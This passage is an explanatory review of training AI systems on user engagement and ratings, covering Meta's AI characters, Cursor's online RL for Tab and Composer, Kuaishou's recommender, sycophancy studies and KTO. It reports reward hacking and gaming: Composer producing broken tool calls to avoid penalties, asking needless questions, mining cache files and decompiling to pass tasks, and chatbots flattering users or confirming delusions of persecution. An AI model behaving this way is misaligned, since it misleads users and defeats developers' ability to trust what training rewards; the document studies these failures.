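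Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods (such as days) in the test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who don't engage. Suppose 50 people spend ten minutes each with a character, and a new version attracts ten more who spend two minutes each. Depth falls from 10 minutes to 8.7, even though nobody uses the product less. Driving away casual users would raise depth, which is a good reason to report breadth as well.

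Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. Version 10 could add pictures without being asked, which was the main reason for a further 2.1% increase. The clearest evidence for the cycle itself comes from an experiment with two models that started from the same point. The model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations outperformed the one trained on prompts from older versions by 1.6% in breadth and 10.6% in depth.

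Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 picked the annotators' preferred answer in 62% of the late-December comparisons that used existing conversations. When the annotators had held the conversations themselves, its accuracy was only 55%, little better than guessing. After Meta added the December data to its training, accuracy rose to 74% and 67%, respectively.

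The focus on engagement seems to have weakened some of the model's other skills. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, while the general-purpose model that Meta started from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Lower scores may be acceptable for a fictional companion, but people also ask such characters for facts and advice. However, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

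### What went wrong with version 12

Before releasing a version, Meta calculated its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% according to the reward model trained on users' conversations, but breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into kinds of answer that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7% against the old version, which supports this explanation. The two reward models were trained on different conversations, so an improvement in quality should have raised both win rates, while a quirk of one model would raise only that model's win rate. These tests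 don't need users, so a company can run them before release and treat a gap this wide as a warning.

Version 12 also used far more emojis, and Meta later changed its data and annotation guidelines to reduce them. But emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain version 12's failure. In one experiment, Meta deleted every emoji from answers before scoring them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of RL because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

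After version 12, Meta set a limit of 65% on win rates and aimed for about 60%. The next three versions did better. This is weak evidence for the exact number, because Meta based the limit on a single failure, and a more accurate reward model might safely allow a higher limit. A win rate far above the usual range is still a sensible reason to look more closely, especially when another reward model gives a conflicting result.

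### Why Meta used clicks only to choose examples

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, sending a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing a comment. Only continuing and thumbs-up proved reliable enough to use, and even these had biases that RL could exploit.

Users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. If someone asks for birthday ideas for her son, the best reply may be to ask how old he is, but she gives the thumbs-up to the list of ideas that follows. A model trained on these ratings would learn to skip the question and write a long list that covers every age.

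Thumbs-up also tend to come at the end of a conversation, when people and characters thank each other and say good night. Rewarding those messages encourages flattery, much as the hearts encouraged goodbyes. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The reward models relied too much on the mood of earlier messages, as well as on recognising the kind of use. A user who has just written "you're the best" will probably approve of the next answer whether or not it is good. In Meta's RL, the earlier conversation was fixed and only the final answer varied, so the effect was mostly that the reward model's scores did little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. If training covered whole conversations, a model could learn to steer people towards the topics and moods that earn approval.

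Meta therefore used the two signals as extra scores when it ranked candidate answers for the next version to imitate. This limits how strongly training optimises for the signals, because Meta can only choose from a fixed number of answers written by existing models, whereas RL keeps producing new ones. But choosing examples this way still optimises for the signals, and a bias too small to notice in one version can build up over several.

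The signal a company chooses matters as much as how strongly it optimizes for it. Users tended to give hearts to replies that ended the conversation, and the assistant trained on those hearts asked fewer questions. Selecting a model for continued conversation rewards the opposite behaviour, because a reply that ends with an intriguing question or leaves out half the answer gives people a reason to write again.

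Because people were assigned at random, the new versions of the characters probably caused people to use them more, but the tests don't show whether those people were better off. Breadth rises when someone enjoys a story with a character every evening, and also when someone who means to cut down keeps coming back. A week is too short to see whether a person has started to sleep less or drift away from friends. Meta could find out by asking people in both groups some months later, including those who had stopped using the product. The company tracked positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60% of answers over the 15 versions, but this measured the characters' tone rather than users' mood.

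## Training continuously on what users do

Meta tested each version of its AI characters on users for a week before building the next one. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, completes a similar cycle in a few hours. It releases a model, records how programmers respond, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model and releases it again the same day. The company became part of SpaceX in August (Cursor, 2026).

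### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first did this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for her to accept with the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so it is sometimes better to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter, which calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions so that it also learned when to show none.

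Jain illustrates the method with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would lower that threshold to 10%, so the model would interrupt people more often.

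This simple reward doesn't account for how useful a suggestion is. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while a whole function that they accept 30% of the time gets 0.05, even if it saves them ten minutes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than Jain's example and accounts for the size of the suggestion.

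The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, programmers who used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100 would now accept about 30 out of 79, and so reject 49 instead of 70. That is a benefit if the accepted suggestions are as useful as before, but Cursor doesn't report whether they are.

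Rejections are harder to record than acceptances. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of Cursor's loop that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule can record a rejection when the programmer was only interrupted, for example by a phone call.

### Why the data have to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, a form of RL. For a model π with adjustable weights θ, a situation *s* and an output *a*, the update follows the direction

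∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · R(*s*, *a*)].

The term ∇log π is the change in the weights that would make that output more likely. Training multiplies it by the reward and averages the result over many examples.

The formula is correct only if the examples come from the current model, and after a single update the existing records come from an older version. Suppose an agent explains its edits too briefly, and users like the few longer explanations it gives. Training on their reactions makes the explanations longer. If the developer keeps using the same records, each update lengthens them further, even past the point where users would find them tedious, because the records contain no reactions to explanations that long. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to train Composer, Cursor's coding agent,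 on fresh data.

A developer can partly correct old data by giving each example the weight

probability under the new version / probability under the old version.

If the old version produced an output 10% of the time and the new one produces it 40% of the time, each old example of that output counts four times. Large weights make the result depend on a few examples, and weighting can't help with an output that the old version never produced.

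Cursor releases each new version of its model and collects users' reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab. GitHub has trained a similar model using a grader it designed. The grader can score new outputs without waiting for users, but it may make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

Stale data are a problem in simulated training too. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for Composer, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model's weights may change while a practice session is still running. He thinks the resulting loss may be "a few percent", but waiting for every session to finish would leave half the computing capacity idle.

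Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has measured how much fresh data can help its video recommender, OneRec. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes two versions trained on about the same number of examples of viewers' behaviour. One learned only from reactions to videos that an older system had picked, while the other also learned from reactions to OneRec's own picks. The table compares each version with the previous OneRec model on the main app.

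| | Older system's picks only | OneRec's own picks included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Time watching videos | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

Most measures improved when the model could learn from the results of its own choices, although watch time rose by less.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

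Composer can read files, run commands and edit code across a whole project. Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training uses these to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

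Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments. According to Jackson and colleagues, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and training on live sessions avoids simulating that person.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. If they are relative changes, the effect on complaints is small. For example, if users had complained after 100 of every 1,000 responses, they would now complain after about 97.

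Like Copilot's acceptance rate, the figures for edits and complaints probably measure something close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence of better code. An agent can raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting fewer difficult ones. Tab's figures include the number of suggestions, so readers can check for this, but Cursor did not publish the number of edits in the Composer test.

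A fast loop can only use reactions that arrive quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a programmer to undo a clumsy change but too short for many bugs to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

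Cursor originally threw away training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Leaving an example out of the average has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, and zero is better than a penalty. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success earns

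0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average, so a broken call scores higher than an honest attempt. Training didn't need to reward the broken calls. It made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely, which left more probability for other outputs, and nothing pushed the broken calls back down.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that a penalty can fail in a long session, because one bad call among hundreds barely changes the reward. For that later model, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. It then trained the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it.

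Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she doesn't, and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question is better for the score. If the request was ambiguous and her answer raises the chance to 80%, asking was right. But if the task is just hard and the chance stays at 40%, another question will still score higher than an edit, no matter how many the agent has already asked.

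Cursor saw in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it. It has not published the new formula, but a penalty of 0.3 per question would work in this example. On the hard task, asking first would score −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, which is worse than editing at once. On the ambiguous task, asking first would score −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3, which is better than editing at once. A penalty of 0.9 would be too high, because the agent would then score higher by guessing what an ambiguous request meant than by asking.

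### What users can and can't notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so their reactions to each attempted hack alert developers to the problem.

Their own two cases give this argument only limited support. Users must have found the broken tool calls annoying, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance had no effect on training. Cursor noticed that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Jackson and colleagues also say, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, but in both cases the reward had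 failed to capture it.

Developers also catch cheating in simulations. To create practice tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working software and had the model rebuild them. In one task, the model recovered the description of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Monitoring tools that use AI agents found both tricks. A customer who only wanted the feature back might have been delighted with the same behaviour, but it is a fault in training because the model earns the reward without practising the skill.

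Users easily notice delays and false alarms, but often can't tell when a tool has missed something. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, trained a bug detector on code with known bugs and had its staff try early versions. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers saw it flag many harmless changes, so the team changed the reward to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The team also measured how soon testers switched away from the tool, and penalised slow answers according to the share of people who would have left by then. When this penalty applied from the start of training, the model tended to answer very quickly but analyse the code shallowly and miss real bugs. Training for accuracy first and adding the penalty later worked better.

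A tester who switches away after 20 seconds leaves a record of her impatience, but she can't react to a bug that neither she nor the tool has found. Feng and colleagues could measure the missed bugs because they already knew where the bugs were. This is also a reason to be cautious about Composer's lower latency, because a faster agent is an improvement only if it checks its work as carefully as before.

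The OneRec Team make a stronger claim than Cursor. They say that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking, though later in their report they say more cautiously that such rewards reduce the risk. Their reward compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched others of similar length. The top quarter of viewings earn 1, videos that get a "dislike" or other explicit negative feedback earn −1, and the rest earn 0. The previous version of OneRec relied on a reward model. Removing it prevents training from exploiting that model's wrong predictions, but watch time is also an imperfect measure, since people may watch a video to the end because it keeps promising a revelation that never comes.

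In an A/B test, training directly on user signals raised time in the main app by 0.30%, against 0.27% with a reward model. The reward model did much better on comments (+15.5% against +0.9%) and on forwarding videos to others (+12.0% against +0.8%). The OneRec Team explain that the reward model combined several goals, while the reward from user signals depended mainly on watch time. The test didn't measure reward hacking under either method.

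When the new recommender handled all the traffic in a separate test group, likes on the main app rose by 15% and comments by 29%. But views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and by 36.7% on a second app, Kuaishou Lite. The new version also had a different internal design, so the reward may not be the only cause. Viewers' reactions could hardly have corrected the drop, because viewers can't object to missing videos they don't know exist. The drop hurts new video-makers, whose interests the reward does not include.

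### Waiting for a sale

A company can rely less on what people notice at the time if it waits to see how things turn out. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, describes a system that ranks potential customers for the sales staff of an electric-car maker. Staff give priority to the top 10,000 each day, and the system earns a reward if a customer "locks in" a purchase within 30 days. For a buyer whom the model ranked in position *r* and who commits after τ days, the reward is

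R = (1 / log₂(*r* + 1)) × (1 − τ / 30).

The reward is 0 for someone who doesn't buy, 0.9 for a buyer ranked first who commits after three days, and 0.09 if that buyer is ranked 1,000th. This makes the reward smallest for buyers the model ranked too low, though it could learn most from them. Another part of the training objective limits this effect by counting all buyers equally. In an offline test, including position in the reward raised the share of the top 10,000 who bought from 7.18% to 7.56%.

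Zhang tested the system for 160 days in two provinces. Half the sales specialists used a model that learned from new sales every month, and the other half used the original model.

| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in each group | 60 | 80 |
| Sales with monthly updates | 2,142 | 2,653 |
| Sales without updates | 2,046 | 2,441 |
| Increase | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Reported p-value | 0.047 | 0.002 |

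The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the updates had no effect. Province A's p-value of 0.047 looks too low, because if sales were independent events, chance alone would produce a gap of 96 or more about 14% of the time. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for Province B, and the combined increase of 6.9% is also unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang argues that the updated model's advantage compounds as the system learns, and attributes its poor first 70 days in Province A to a warm-up period. But if the first update had to wait for a full 30-day window, both groups used the same model until late January. In that case, updating can't explain the early part of Province A's deficit or most of Province B's 12.5% lead in January. From February onwards, sales with the updated model were 6.9% higher in Province A and 8.6% higher in Province B. The monthly advantage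 grew steadily in Province B but not in Province A, and Zhang reports identical offline scores after one round of updates and after four, which is hard to reconcile with compounding.

The test also compares an updated model with one that is never updated, but many companies would retrain their model on recent sales anyway. Zhang's offline results suggest that ordinary retraining would have helped only a little. The share of buyers in the top 10,000 was 6.37% for the original model, 6.61% after retraining on new sales, and 7.56% for the full system.

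Waiting for sales slows learning. A model updated monthly gets about five updates in 160 days, while one updated every five hours gets more than 750. Only about 1.5% of potential customers buy, so most examples contain little information. Zhang suggests using test drives and showroom visits as earlier signals, but some people take test drives with no intention of buying a car.

A sale also depends partly on how hard the staff tried. Suppose two people are equally interested, but the model ranks one higher, so a specialist phones her five times and she buys. The records then appear to confirm the ranking, although the calls may have caused the sale. The company could check by having staff follow up with some customers chosen at random. Zhang leaves this exploration to future work.

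A sale also doesn't show whether the car suits the buyer. SalesLoop only decides whom the staff should contact, so it can't mislead customers. A chatbot trained on the same reward would talk to customers itself, and it could increase its reward by exaggerating how far the car can travel on one charge.

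## When people approve of answers that harm them

If a sales chatbot tells a customer that a car can travel 600 kilometres on one charge, she may give the chat an honest five-star rating before she has driven the car.

### Why an honest rating can mislead

Williams and colleagues point out that even an honest user may approve of a bad answer because she likes being agreed with, because the harm hasn't appeared yet, or because she can't see what is wrong. For example, a tenant who asks how much notice his landlord must give can tell whether the explanation is clear, but not whether it matches the law where he lives.

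An answer can also strengthen a mistaken belief, and the user then judges the answer by that belief. Suppose a woman wrongly suspects her neighbour of reading her letters, and a chatbot agrees with her. She will think the answer accurate, and the more it convinces her, the higher she will rate it. Asking her to rate it again a year later may not help, because she may still suspect her neighbour.

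### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1.5 million randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for harm of this kind. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over decisions that should express their own values, such as what to write to an ex-partner. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually shows only what might happen to the user.

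A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each type of harm in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

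Opus 4.5 found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, or roughly 1,140. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily. Potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In some of the worst cases, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Flattering agreement was a more common cause than invented facts.

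To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for types of harm and four for circumstances such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe".

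A sample of 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, also can't confirm a rate as low as 0.076%. If Opus 4.5 wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases would be mistakes. In a separate test, Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have graded moderate or severe for some type of harm. The 0.076% is best read as a rough indication that such conversations are rare.

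Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. Most of them still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The researchers think both figures are too low, because someone who comes to regret an action may never go back and tell the chatbot.

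### How users rated such conversations

The team then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code doesn't fully explain it.

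Among conversations where harm seemed to have happened, those in which users had adopted a false belief also received an above-average share of thumbs-up. The share was much lower when users had acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't really their own. This would fit with people marking an answer down once they notice the harm. Someone with a false belief doesn't know it's false, whereas a man who has upset his girlfriend with a message the AI wrote knows that something went wrong.

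However, the way conversations were labeled probably produces part of this result. Thanking Claude or writing "you've opened my eyes" could count as a sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and people who write such things are likely to press thumbs-up. Expressions of regret counted as signs of the other harms, and people who regret following advice are likely to press thumbs-down. Under the grading instructions, a user's objections also counted as a sign of lower potential for false beliefs. If a chatbot confirms a conspiracy theory and the user argues back, the conversation may get both a lower grade for potential harm and a thumbs-down, which would leave the more satisfied users in the group graded as having high potential for harm.

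Users also chose whether to rate a conversation. If satisfied users were especially likely to rate the conversations that distorted their beliefs, those conversations would get a higher share of thumbs-up ratings even if they satisfied users no more often than other conversations did.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't randomly assign users to receive one kind of answer or the other. Someone who wants reassurance about her marriage may like any sympathetic reply, including an accurate one. They acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. They also point out that a rating applies to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for a useful recipe that came before the bad advice.

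Anthropic's training relies partly on preference models, which are reward models trained on judgements of which answer is better. The researchers tested whether one of these also favoured harmful answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite harmful replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from increasingly large samples. If the model had favoured harmful replies, their share among its picks would have risen with sample size, but it changed little in either direction. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers therefore didn't show the strong bias that users' ratings seem to have, but it didn't remove the harmful answers either.

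### Experiments with flattering answers

Experiments can avoid self-selection by assigning answers at random. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after supportive replies than after critical ones.

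| | Imagined conflict, replies varied in tone | Imagined conflict, replies labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
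| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. The difference in quality ratings in the live chats was fairly small. Based on its margin of error, we can estimate that a random person from the supported group would give a higher rating than one from the criticised group about 59% of the time. But a company comparing two versions of its system on thousands of users would easily detect a difference of that size.

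Participants didn't seem to recognise the supportive replies as biased, since they rated both kinds as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026). Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but didn't make it less persuasive. A warm, human-like tone had little effect on their ratings or their judgement of the conflict, which suggests that the important factor was whether the reply took their side.

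These experiments can't show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them, because they included no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read "neutral" replies as support. It's also unclear whether the live chats made anyone's judgement worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. Participants who said they intended to apologise, or to use the chatbot again, may not have done so.

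Supportive answers can also leave factual mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one, and took a quiz before and after. Those who used the less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to correct or neutral ones.

### How much agreement people want

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one chatbot model, GPT‑5.4-mini. They told one to judge claims on their merits, one to be supportive, and one to agree almost regardless of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions and served as the baseline. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the final answer was correct 82% of the time for the version told to judge claims on their merits, 60% for the baseline, and 9% for the version told to agree.

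Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the version that judged claims on their merits lower than the version without instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two agreeable versions scored no better than the one without instructions. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the version that judged claims on their merits, against 3.6% with the version without instructions, though they changed their opinions about equally often with both.

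The accuracy figures come from separate tests and the discussions concerned matters of opinion, so participants didn't knowingly choose agreement over accuracy. They may simply have found the independent version cold. Tone made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for longer discussions of politics.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it reduced the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions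 by 0.22 standard deviations, and on questions with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this benefit, but it didn't leave people further apart than having no chat did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, so in this case their ratings favored the chatbot that benefited them more.

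Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred support to criticism. Naveed and Fain found that people liked an ordinary chatbot more than a more independent one, and no less than a flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that flattery beyond the ordinary level put people off. These results could all fit a pattern in which ratings rise as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, level off near the behaviour of today's models, and fall when the flattery becomes obvious. People can notice strong flattery. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones.

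If this is right, ratings partly protect a company from making its chatbot much more flattering, but they also discourage it from making the chatbot disagree more. The protection isn't reliable, since the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy had done well in A/B tests. The subject probably matters too. People may be more willing to hear that they are wrong about an investment puzzle than about a quarrel with a sister, because they have less pride at stake in the puzzle.

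### The case for trusting users

Companies should still use ratings, because users often notice needless refusals and errors that the model does not detect. If a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous and a chatbot tells her only to consult a professional, her thumbs-down is probably a better guide than a rule that treats every question about overdoses as suspicious. Even in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, low ratings flagged many of the messages that people regretted sending.

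Overriding users' preferences can also be paternalistic. In one of the invented conversations used to test the preference model, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both replies advise keeping it off, but one only gives instructions, while the other adds "you know your kid and your situation best" and asks how things are going. The researchers' grader classified the direct reply as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it 1.25, against 0.56 for the other. A parent may reasonably want instructions here, and it's hard to see what harm they would do. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily disempowering, and that their grader sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because only one contained such a phrase.

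People also disagree about whether validation is good for them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online discussions, found that some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work came from flattery. Others valued ChatGPT's support and used it as a form of therapy. Removing all validation would help the first group but deprive the second of support they value.

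### When a later judgement should count for more

Immediate approval is weak evidence of lasting benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits to psychological or social well-being. In one of them, people readily followed the AI's personal advice, so a company couldn't have detected the lack of lasting benefit from their willingness to follow it. The advice didn't necessarily do harm, and it may still have solved a practical problem.

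A later rating has its own faults. Suppose a chatbot advises a man to accept a job, and the employer goes bankrupt after a fraud that nobody could have foreseen. He may blame advice that was sensible when he got it. In a simple model, with both ratings on the same scale,

immediate rating = benefit + pleasure in agreement,

later rating = benefit + luck.

If the company compares versions using many people's ratings, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but the pleasure of being agreed with doesn't, because the more flattering version gives nearly everyone more of it. Suppose an honest version has an average benefit of 5.0, a flattering one has 4.7, and flattery adds 0.5 to immediate ratings. The flattering version scores higher in immediate ratings, by 5.2 to 5.0, but lower in later ones, by 4.7 to 5.0. If later ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference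 is about 0.09 with 1,000 ratings of each version. With 100 ratings of each, it is about 0.28, almost as large as the 0.3 difference.

This argument fails if the flattering answer left people with a lasting false belief, because that belief will raise the later rating too. A later judgement therefore deserves more weight when the person has learned something relevant from a source other than the chatbot. A tenant whose solicitor tells him that the notice period was wrong can now judge the answer better, but the woman who suspects her neighbour can't if all her new evidence comes from further chats.

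For some requests, the first judgement is the one that matters. If someone asks for a bedtime story and her children love it, their indifference a month later doesn't make it a bad story. For others, the answer depends on when the company asks. A woman who leaves her partner on a chatbot's advice may feel relieved that evening, miss him terribly after a week and be glad she left after a year. If she has stopped using the chatbot by then, a survey of its current users won't reach her.

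## What models learn when they are trained to win approval

If users sometimes approve of answers that harm them, a model trained on their approval may learn to give more of those answers. In an early controlled demonstration, first posted in November 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad advice, and tracked how the models' behaviour changed.

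### Learning from thumbs alone

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on answers individually labeled good or bad. The method doesn't need pairs of answers, which users rarely supply, or a separate reward model.

For a conversation *x* and an answer *y*, KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π₀:

*r* = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)).

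If *r* is positive, training has made the answer more likely. KTO then gives the example a value,

*v* = λ₊ σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for a thumbs-up, and *v* = λ₋ σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a thumbs-down,

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the loss of Meta's reward model. In the version that *DSTC* (2024), a paper on code-writing models, sets out, *z* is the average KL divergence between the two models. Training minimises the average of λ − *v*, using the λ that goes with each label.

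Suppose both λs are 1, β is 0.1 and *z* is 0. An answer whose probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.5. If training makes an answer that got a thumbs-up ten times more likely, *r* is 2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. Making a disliked answer ten times less likely lowers the loss by the same amount.

The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses differently from gains. In KTO, *z* is the reference point and the λs are the weights, which a developer can adjust when one kind of rating is much rarer than the other. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO performed as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs.

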